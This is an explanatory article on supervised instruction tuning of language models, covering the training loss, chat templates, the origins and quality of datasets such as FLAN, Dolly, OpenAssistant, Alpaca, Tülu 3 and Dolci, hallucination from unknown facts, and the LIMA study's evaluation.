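# Supervised Instruction Tuning of Language Models: Data Sources, Data Quality and Hallucination from Unknown Facts

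## What is supervised instruction tuning, and what does it change in a language model?

Supervised instruction tuning is a stage in making AI assistants that further trains a language model on examples pairing an instruction with a good response, so that it carries out requests instead of merely continuing text. Developers start from a base model, a language model that has only been pretrained. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of raw text.

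Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means training a base model to reproduce given target responses, token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT in which the targets are responses to instructions. An instruction paired with the response the model should imitate is called a demonstration.

Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also produce more questions, or a remark that this is an important question somebody once raised. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that all of these are valid continuations because they all follow questions in ordinary text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *RLHF Book*, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a tuned model would reply that the capital of France is Paris.

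OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares two models' outputs for a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the tuned version, began, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. On a webpage, one exercise in explaining something to children would probably be followed by another.

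That pair somewhat overstates what SFT does, because InstructGPT was also trained on human preferences. An exercise in the RLHF Book isolates the effect of SFT by running it alone on a base model with one billion parameters and printing the model's output every 50 training steps. At step 0, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled formatting. A few hundred steps later, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops generating text.

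SFT also does more than a well-written prompt can. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters preferred GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt to plain GPT-3, and preferred GPT-3 after SFT to both. But the gain depends on how much the request differs from ordinary text. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tuned model, FLAN, beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that were mostly sentence completions, where an instruction adds almost nothing.

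The difference between base and tuned models has also become smaller since 2022. Newer base models are more flexible, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* attributes to better data mixtures and to mid-training, a later phase of next-token training on more carefully chosen data.

### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software has to convert a conversation into that form, following a rule called the chat template. The template gives each message a role ("system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's) and puts special marker tokens around it. For a single question, a typical sequence is a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end-of-turn token.

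The markers are arbitrary, but a model depends on the ones in its training data. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which develops much of the open-source software for language models, compares two chat models trained from the same base model but with different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, according to the guide. When someone uses a chat model, the software supplies everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the software omits that marker, the model may continue the user's message.

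A tuned model still continues a sequence, as a base model does. Tuning changes which continuations are probable after the marker that begins the assistant's turn.

Each target response ends with an end-of-turn token. The model learns to predict this token like any other, and at use time the software stops generating when it appears. Developers therefore have to make sure that the stop token in their software is the one in the template. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training program, warns that some base models come with a chat template but still need their stop token matched to it before their responses will end properly.

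### The loss, with a worked example

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from reproducing the demonstration. This number is the loss. Write $x$ for the prompt in its template, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target response including the end-of-turn token, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns when its weights are $\theta$. The loss for one demonstration is

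$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The formula takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next in the demonstration, then averages these values over the response. A probability of 1 contributes zero, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

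Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the target response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-turn token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

| Target token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| full stop | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| end of turn | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Mean | | 0.77 |

The three terms add up to 2.303, so the loss, their average, is about 0.77. Raising $e$ to the power of minus the loss converts it to a probability of about 0.46, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. No Starch Press' *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a handbook chapter, uses the same conversion to show that when the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.8, the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 0.1 to about 0.165.

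During supervised instruction tuning, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens of the demonstration, even where it would have written something else. This lets the computer process all positions in one parallel pass, but, as No Starch Press notes, it gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

Second, the prompt shapes every prediction but contributes no terms of its own. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, expresses this with a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that do not:

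$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

In the full form, the sums run over all demonstrations together. Setting the mask to 1 for every response token gives standard SFT. A long response then has more influence than a short one because it has more tokens. In a conversation with several turns, developers choose whether to count all the assistant's messages or only the last.

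Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention and may not be the best choice. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared weightings on five language models and found that giving prompt tokens a low-to-moderate weight generally worked better than giving them none.

### Changing the weights

The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. An algorithm called an optimizer moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of demonstrations. If the three probabilities in the example were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 some steps later, the loss would have dropped to about 0.44.

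The lower the probability $p$ that the model gives a target token, the harder training pushes towards that token. The model computes a raw score for each candidate token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the upward push on the target's score is proportional to $1 - p$. In the worked example, $1 - p$ is 0.5 for "Paris", 0.75 for the full stop and 0.2 for the end-of-turn token.

SFT changes the model in much smaller steps than pretraining does. In OLMo 2, an open model the RLHF Book uses as its example, the peak learning rate (the setting that scales each step) was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, a thirtieth as much. Larger steps could damage the general abilities the model gained in pretraining.

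A lower loss on unseen demonstrations does not always mean better responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models for 16 epochs, or full passes through the data. The loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after the first epoch, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but human raters preferred the responses that came from longer training.

### What the formula leaves out

The only thing about the model that affects the loss is the probability it gives to each target token, regardless of the reason for that probability.

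Suppose a demonstration asks where a certain person was born, and the model gives the first token of the correct town a probability of 0.25. The model may be able to produce the fact reliably but usually start its answer with different words. Or it may have learned nothing about the fact in pretraining and be spreading its probability over four likely towns. In both cases, the loss on that token is 1.386 and the gradient on its score is the same. Goldberg makes this distinction between answers the model has and answers it lacks, and observes that supervised training pushes the model to associate the answer with the question either way.

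The same holds when the target response is "I don't know". The loss falls as that response becomes more probable, even for questions the model could have answered correctly. SFT therefore rewards reproducing the target whether or not the model had any grounds for it. This follows from the loss formula, but whether it leads tuned models to invent facts is an empirical question that depends on what they generalize from many such examples.

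### Where SFT sits in the making of an assistant

SFT traditionally comes after pretraining and before training on preferences or rewards. The three-step procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT in 2022 made this order standard.

1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on GPT-3 with roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. From these rankings, over 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a separate network that scores a response by how much people would like it.
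3. The tuned model wrote its own responses to 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores.

In step 1 (SFT), the model learns only from text written by others. In step 3, it learns from its own responses and the scores they receive, including bad scores, which SFT cannot give. OpenAI said the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

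In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model made reinforcement learning central to the training recipe. By 2026, many developers were training separate specialist models and combining them into one, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). *InfiX-V1* (2026) follows this pattern, with SFT as its first stage. SFT can also come last. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) was trained on examples in its chat template as early as mid-training. Its developers then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, merged them, and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens.

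### Parametric knowledge and two kinds of hallucination

Parametric knowledge consists of the facts a model can produce from its weights alone. Researchers measure it with closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions without documents to consult.

Testing whether a base model knows a fact takes some care, because the model may fail to answer for unrelated reasons. Researchers usually put a few solved examples before the question and ask it repeatedly with different examples. A fact counts as known if the model can produce it under this questioning, and as unknown otherwise. Studies differ in where they set the threshold. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, kept only facts that the model got right with every set of examples or with none.

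A hallucination is a fluent but false claim about facts. A fine-tuned model can hallucinate in two ways, and much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them.

A tuned model may make claims about things it never learned. For example, if no pretraining text gave the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century surveyor, the tuned model may still name a plausible market town when asked. Tuning did not erase the correct answer in this case, because the model did not have it before tuning.

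Fine-tuning may also make a model forget facts it knew. This is called factual forgetting, and it occurs when a fine-tuned model wrongly answers a question that it answered correctly before. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. Afterwards, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

Testing a model before tuning is the only way to tell whether a false answer it gives afterwards comes from forgetting or invention. A model that says "Milan is in Greece" after tuning has forgotten a fact if it used to place Milan in Italy, and has made up the answer if it had never placed Milan anywhere.

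Papers use the word "hallucination" for both, and for other things. Kaplan and colleagues use it only for forgetting, though their title sounds broader. The hallucination rates that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT measure how often the model added details that were not in the text the user had supplied for a task.

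## Where do the training demonstrations come from?

Supervised instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce its target responses whatever they contain, so it matters a good deal who wrote them. Researchers first took the responses from existing datasets. Companies and volunteers then wrote new ones, and since 2023 language models have written most of the responses in the large open datasets.

### Existing datasets rewritten as instructions

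Long before instruction tuning, researchers had built datasets for single language tasks, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, English sentences with French translations, and news articles with summaries. These datasets already paired inputs with correct outputs, so they needed only instructions to serve as demonstrations. Wei and colleagues at Google added instructions to 62 such datasets to create the training data for FLAN.

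Each dataset has ten templates written by hand, which are instructions with gaps that a program fills from the dataset's records. One finished example opens with a short biography of Joey Heindle, a German singer who came fifth in a television contest despite bad reviews from the jury every week. Next comes a question about whether the paragraph supports the conclusion that "Joey Heindle was highly disliked by people on television", with the options yes, no and impossible to say. The target response is the single word "Yes". The record came from a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. It contained only the biography, the claim and the label, and the template added the question.

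Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgment of one. The list of options was included in the prompt to show the model which wording counts. Without it, "yes" may get a low probability only because the model divides the probability among several ways of agreeing, such as "correct" and "that's right".

Because the datasets differed greatly in size, the team kept at most 30,000 examples of each, then sampled from a dataset with $n$ examples in proportion to $\min(n, 3000)$. A dataset with 200 examples therefore had a weight of 200 and one with 30,000 had a weight of 3,000, so the larger one supplied 15 times as many training examples. Sampling in proportion to size would have made it 150 times as many.

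The base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Tuning it took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the tuned model would follow instructions for types of task that were absent from its tuning data. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and trained a separate model for each test, excluding the entire cluster being tested. For example, the model tested on translation had been tuned on no translation demonstrations. Where two clusters were similar, such as inference and paraphrase detection, they excluded both. Some earlier researchers had excluded only the test dataset, so a model could still be trained on the same task using other datasets.

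With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt. On one version of TriviaQA, a closed-book quiz, the base model answered 18.4% of the questions correctly with no solved examples in the prompt and 55.1% with ten. FLAN answered 55.0% correctly with no solved examples, although its training had included no closed-book questions. Tuning raised accuracy about as much as the ten examples did, and there is no sign in these figures that it added any facts.

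The team then tested which parts of the training data mattered. They held out three clusters for testing and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with almost every addition and was still rising at the seventh, though sentiment analysis contributed little. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised performance by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised the team, who had written ten to keep the model from depending on one wording.

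Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. I would not treat these sizes as a general threshold.

 
Alpaca, discussed below, had only 7 billion parameters and took to instruction tuning well, from a different base model and with different data.

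The last experiment trained two models without instructions. The training data for one contained only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by its French translation. The data for the other added only the name of the task and dataset before each input.

| Input in training | Input in the test | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
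| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| No instructions | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The score of 37.3 exaggerates the effect, because the model trained on bare inputs saw no instructions until the test. But the model given dataset names in both training and testing had no such mismatch, and it still scored eight points below FLAN. Its higher score on inference came largely from one dataset with 56 test questions. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough by itself, and the model also needs to see the tasks described in ordinary language.

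Researchers build this kind of dataset around tasks they can score automatically, but people mostly ask for other things. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million FLAN examples and compared it with GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations from their contractors. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the FLAN version only about 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test somewhat favoured the contractors' data, since some of their training prompts came from the same customer interface.

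Natural Instructions took its instructions from the guidelines that dataset makers had written for crowdworkers (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). Its successor, Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), has more than 1,600 tasks, each with a written definition and examples of good and bad answers. Google's 2022 Flan collection combined Super-NaturalInstructions with the original FLAN data and other sources to reach about 1,800 tasks. It also added prompts with solved examples and target responses that work through the reasoning before giving the answer.

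### People writing responses

OpenAI paid people to write responses to the kinds of requests its customers made. Ouyang and colleagues found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write responses to sensitive prompts. The team chose applicants whose judgements agreed with its own and whose writing it rated highly.

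The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, and the other 1,430 came from customers. Customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions, so there were few such prompts to collect at the start. Some contractor prompts contained an instruction with several solved examples, and the team made multiple demonstrations from a single instruction by drawing different sets of examples. The training set therefore had fewer distinct tasks than prompts.

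OpenAI did not release the demonstrations, but the paper prints sample prompts. One is a list of short questions with answers. The answer about Batman is that he is a comic book character, the answer about the invented word "torsalplexity" is just a question mark, and the last question, about the capital of California, has no answer. A suitable demonstration would be one word, "Sacramento". Most real demonstrations were also short. The median length was 18 tokens for responses to contractors' prompts and 39 for responses to customers' prompts.

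OpenAI told the contractors who produced the training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. A contractor who only partly remembered a fact therefore had a reason to attempt an answer, which the model would then be trained to imitate.

Databricks, a software company, asked its employees to write demonstrations and published them in 2023 as Dolly. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports that Dolly contains 15,011 records and has a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. The records fall into eight categories, including brainstorming, summarization and two kinds of question answering. According to *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the length of models' responses, each record can also have a context field for supporting text.

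Dolly's "closed" question-answering records include a reference passage and its "open" ones don't, which matters for hallucination. In one closed record, the question is when Virgin Australia started operating. The answer, 31 August 2000, is in the accompanying passage about the airline, so a model can learn to find it there. In one open record, the question is why camels can survive for long without water. The employee who answered it wrote that the fat in their humps keeps them hydrated, which is a popular misconception. A model trained on this record has to produce that claim from its weights.

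Ziems and colleagues see ethical and scientific advantages in data whose writers consented and were credited and paid, but note that such data is rare because of the labour involved. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAssistant, a project started by the German non-profit LAION, tried to avoid the cost of this labour by using volunteers.

The volunteers built conversation trees. A tree starts with one prompt, and several people reply to it as the assistant. Others then continue from those replies as the user, and each continuation can receive several assistant replies. Every path from the first prompt down through the tree is a conversation that a model can train on. In one tree, the first prompt asks for a short introduction to monopsony, a market with a single buyer, with labour-market examples and citations of research, and a user follows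 one of the replies with "Now explain it to a dog".

A website split the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the user or the assistant, label someone else's message for quality and rule-breaking, or rank assistant replies. Writing opening prompts was so popular that a lottery decided which ones would be extended into conversation trees. Replying as the assistant took longer, often involved outside research, and earned more points on the site's leaderboards.

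Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs. The rule compares replies two at a time and accepts the majority preferences from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. For example, if two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, all three prefer A to C and B to C, and two prefer A to B. The merged ranking is therefore A, B, C.

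The ranking guidelines also placed a reply that admits to not knowing below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. In SFT, a developer can use this ordering only to choose which replies become targets.

Moderation also relied on the volunteers. The software deleted messages that several people had marked as spam, while human moderators reviewed those marked for hate speech, personal information or sexual content. Moderators also used a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints against them. Users could be banned for pasting in text from ChatGPT, and the team searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" to find it. The team admitted that some copied text probably remained.

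OpenAssistant Conversations contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers, along with 461,292 quality ratings. The dataset is smaller for training purposes than these totals suggest. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 were opening prompts that had not yet been selected for replies, and only 10,968 were complete. The complete trees contain 92,365 messages, mostly in English and Spanish.

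A small number of enthusiasts wrote much of this material. Kilcher and colleagues describe the annotators as 89.1% male, with a median age of 26, but these figures appear to come from a survey of 270 people on the project's chat server. The figures probably describe the most active members better than the whole group.

The team's own models show how much the choice of data can affect results. The team fine-tuned two versions of Falcon, a base model with 40 billion parameters, one on the top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations alone and the other on a mixture of OpenAssistant, Dolly, school mathematics, programming examples and other data. In a chat ranking with language models as judges, the OpenAssistant-only version scored 1192, ChatGPT 1110 and the mixed version 1053. On OpenAI's collection of ability tests, the OpenAssistant-only version scored lowest at 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the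 mixed version and 0.87 for ChatGPT. A model can evidently rank well in chat while lacking much of what those tests require.

### Models writing responses

In December 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues published Self-Instruct, a method by which a language model writes almost all of its own training data. It starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people, each with an instruction and a sample response, and repeats a loop:

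1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two by the model, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers.
3. GPT-3 writes examples. For most tasks it writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the response. For classification it writes the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise it tends to produce inputs that all have the same label.
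4. Simple filters remove instructions about things like images, which the model cannot process, along with malformed examples and identical inputs that have conflicting responses.
5. A deduplication step rejects any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool. The rest join the pool, and the loop begins again.

Self-Instruct measures the similarity of two instructions with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that both share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $k$ words and the two instructions have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is $2k/(m+n)$. Self-Instruct accepts a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every existing one.

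Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea". The candidate "Write a poem about the moon" shares five of its six words with that instruction and scores $10/12$, or 0.83, so the program rejects it as a near-copy. "Suggest a title for a poem about the sea" also shares five words, but it has nine in total and scores $10/15$, or 0.67, so the program accepts it. The filter misses paraphrases such as "Compose verses on the ocean", which scores only 0.18 although it asks for nearly the same thing as the original.

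The loop produced about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples. When an expert reviewed a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. None of the filters checks whether a response is true.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues made the method famous a few months later with *Alpaca*. They used the same 175 seed tasks but replaced the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. To simplify the process, they also spelled out the requirements for new tasks in the prompt, requested 20 tasks at a time, stopped treating classification tasks separately, and generated only one example per instruction. A typical record pairs a request for three tips for staying healthy with a numbered list recommending a balanced diet, exercise and sleep.

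This gave the Stanford team 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, to produce Alpaca took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five students on the team then compared responses from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

That result seemed to show that $600 could buy a copy of a leading model. A later study tested this conclusion more rigorously on models imitating ChatGPT. Taori and colleagues described their own evaluation as limited in scale and diversity. They reported toxic output, stereotypes, fluent misinformation and especially hallucination, which seemed common even compared with text-davinci-003. For instance, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. The researchers did not report LLaMA's answer, so it is unclear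 whether Alpaca lost the correct answer during fine-tuning or never had it and made one up.

Alpaca also trained a small model on responses from a more capable one, whereas Self-Instruct had trained GPT-3 on its own output. Alpaca's training responses could therefore mention facts that the small model had not learned in pretraining.

OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research, alongside LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures.

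### The open mixtures of 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine all these sources. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published some of the best-documented mixtures. According to *DynamixSFT* (2025), the institute's Tülu 2 mixture had about 320,000 examples, including 100,000 from the Flan collection, 114,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and the thousand examples of LIMA, a small, carefully chosen set.

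Its successor, Tülu 3, is almost three times as large. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training datasets, reports that the team collected 23.3 million candidate prompts and ended up with 939,344 examples, about 4% as many. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the team identified skills in which a model trained on the Tülu 2 data fell behind the best models, then found or generated data for each skill and tuned a separate model on it. The team kept the best mixture for each skill, combined these mixtures, and then added and removed datasets while checking the test results. It also removed examples that overlapped with the tests.

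About 281,000 of the examples, or 30%, come from prompts that a model wrote, each based on a particular persona, such as a chemist or a shopkeeper. The personas add variety, since a model simply asked for 100,000 mathematics problems will repeat itself. Another 100,000 examples are real users' conversations with GPT-4.

Based on the dataset sizes that *DynamixSFT* lists, people wrote roughly 215,000 of the responses, or 23%. This estimate counts the responses from FLAN, OpenAssistant, Aya (a multilingual collection), SciRIFF (tasks based on scientific papers) and No Robots (demonstrations by paid writers) as human work. Models wrote nearly all the rest. Only OpenAssistant and No Robots consist of full responses that people wrote to show how an English-speaking assistant should behave, and together they supply about 16,000 examples, less than 2% of all examples.

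*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two SFT datasets in Dolci, the institute's newer data for its OLMo 3 models. Dolci Instruct is for models that answer directly, while Dolci Think is for models that write a reasoning trace, a long passage of working, before they answer. The version of Dolci Think for the smaller OLMo 3 model has 2,268,468 examples.

| Subject | Tülu 3 | Dolci Think |
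|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (with science in Dolci) | 36% | 42% |
| Programming | 15% | 30% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 16% | 20% |
| Safety and refusals | 12% | 4% |
| Multilingual | 11% | 4% |
| Knowledge tasks, tables and other | 11% | 0.2% |

Models wrote nearly every response in Dolci Think. Most came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two open-weight Chinese reasoning models. These responses are typically much longer than FLAN's one-word response about Joey Heindle. A typical record contains a competition problem, then several thousand tokens in which QwQ-32B tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again, and then a clean solution. The loss is computed on the whole response, including the false starts.

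Each mathematics problem from OpenThoughts3, an earlier open dataset, appears up to 16 times with different solutions, so 753,000 examples cover only around 50,000 problems.

Ettinger and colleagues filtered this material heavily. They ran programs against automatically generated test cases and used code to check whether responses followed precise instructions, such as a requested number of paragraphs. They discarded unfinished reasoning, repetitive text, data with unclear or non-commercial licences, and responses that mentioned another developer or reflected Chinese political values. The automated checks work well where a computer can establish the right answer, but none of the filters they list would catch a false date in an answer to a history question. Nor do any compare the facts in a response with what the OLMo base model had already learned.

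To choose the proportions, the team trained models on a common set of 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category. Adding persona-based precise instructions raised the score on a test of instruction following from 35.7 to 70.4, and adding ordinary chat data raised the score on a chat test from 19.0 to 38.5. Almost every category helped with something, so the final mixture includes part of each. Training the finished SFT model further on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, made it worse.

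Newer releases mostly rework this existing data. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model with a different architecture, the institute added examples of calling software tools to Dolci Think and left Dolci Instruct unchanged. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) took prompts from Dolci's preference data, had 24 models write new responses, and paired better responses with worse ones for preference training. About 6% of those pairs start from FLAN prompts, so questions from datasets older than ChatGPT are still being used, with new answers written by models.

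Some collections are much larger. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron mixture, with over 40 million examples, as the largest open collection for post-training. *CausalMix* (2026), a paper on data proportions, draws on OpenDataArena, a quality-scored collection of 63 instruction datasets with nearly 25 million examples.

The licensing problem that Alpaca ran into has become easier to avoid. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning base models into assistants, lists the terms and origins of the public datasets in its SFT mixture. The models it names as sources of responses include DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, all available for download under permissive licences. DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs. However, a dataset may carry restrictions beyond those in its own licence. The Tülu 3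 dataset is free to download, but its GPT-4 conversations came from a service that restricts how people use its outputs.

The table compares the main datasets by origin. The costs are not strictly comparable, since only Alpaca's team published a price for its data.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Size | Main cost | Licence | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Makers of earlier datasets | 62 datasets, up to 30,000 examples each | Writing templates | Varies by dataset | Short answers to tasks few users request |
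| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | About 13,000 prompts | Wages | Not released | Helpfulness ranked above truth |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 records | Staff time | Creative Commons, commercial use allowed | Casual factual errors |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | 10,968 complete trees | Unpaid labour and moderation | Permissive | A few people wrote much of it |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples | Under $500 | Non-commercial | Unchecked model errors |
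| Tülu 3 | Mostly models | 939,344 examples | Generation and testing | Open, with limits on some parts | Mixed quality and mixed terms |
| Dolci Think | Almost entirely models | About 2.27 million examples | Generating long reasoning traces | Open | Facts in chat answers go unchecked |

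## Can a thousand careful examples match tens of thousands of ordinary ones?

Dolci Think has over two thousand times as many examples as LIMA, the set of 1,000 demonstrations that went into the Tülu 2 mixture. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a strong base model needs little more than those 1,000. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, without preference training, and called the resulting model LIMA too. People preferred its answers to those of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The team explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

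### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied widely and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They found most of both on websites. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took popular questions and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10, ran to between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, avoided the first person and did not refer to other answers. One question asks whether the Millennium Falcon was a one-off or mass produced. (It was a heavily customized version of a standard freighter.)

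How-to articles came from wikiHow, with the usual opening "This article" changed to "The following answer". The training examples from Reddit were all fiction, because the site's most popular replies to ordinary questions tend to be jokes. The researchers wrote another 200 prompts and answers, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these prompts were harmful requests, which the researchers partly or fully refused in their answers. The last 50 examples came from Super-NaturalInstructions.

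| Source | Examples | Mean response length (tokens) | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit fiction | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the other two columns. The standard loss counts every response token, so wikiHow articles made up about half of the response text the model was trained on, and the handwritten answers about a tenth. The team cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, which would lower wikiHow's share somewhat. Prompts and responses together came to roughly 750,000 tokens.

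Training ran for 15 epochs in batches of 32, which took about 480 updates for the 1,000 examples. The final model had between 160 and 320 updates, because the team chose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They chose it by hand using 50 development prompts. They could not use the loss to choose, because it got worse on unseen Stack Exchange answers while the quality of the model's responses improved. Ouyang and colleagues had seen much the same with InstructGPT.

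### What "equal or preferred" means

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's on 300 prompts. They could mark either response as "significantly better" or choose neither. LIMA beat the 65B Alpaca model and, by a smaller margin, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Workers preferred LIMA's response or chose neither in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 58% with Google's Bard.

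The 43% sounds close to a draw, but it isn't. If two equally good models tie in a share $t$ of comparisons, each gets an "equal or preferred" score of

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

which is above one half whenever there are ties. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 picked LIMA's response over its own 19% of the time. If people picked LIMA about as often, the other 24 points were ties, and a real equal of GPT-4 would have scored 62%. GPT-4 won outright in 57% of the human comparisons, about three times as often as LIMA on this estimate. Even the 58% against Bard may hide a loss. Bard won 42%, so LIMA won more often only if fewer than 16% of the comparisons were ties.

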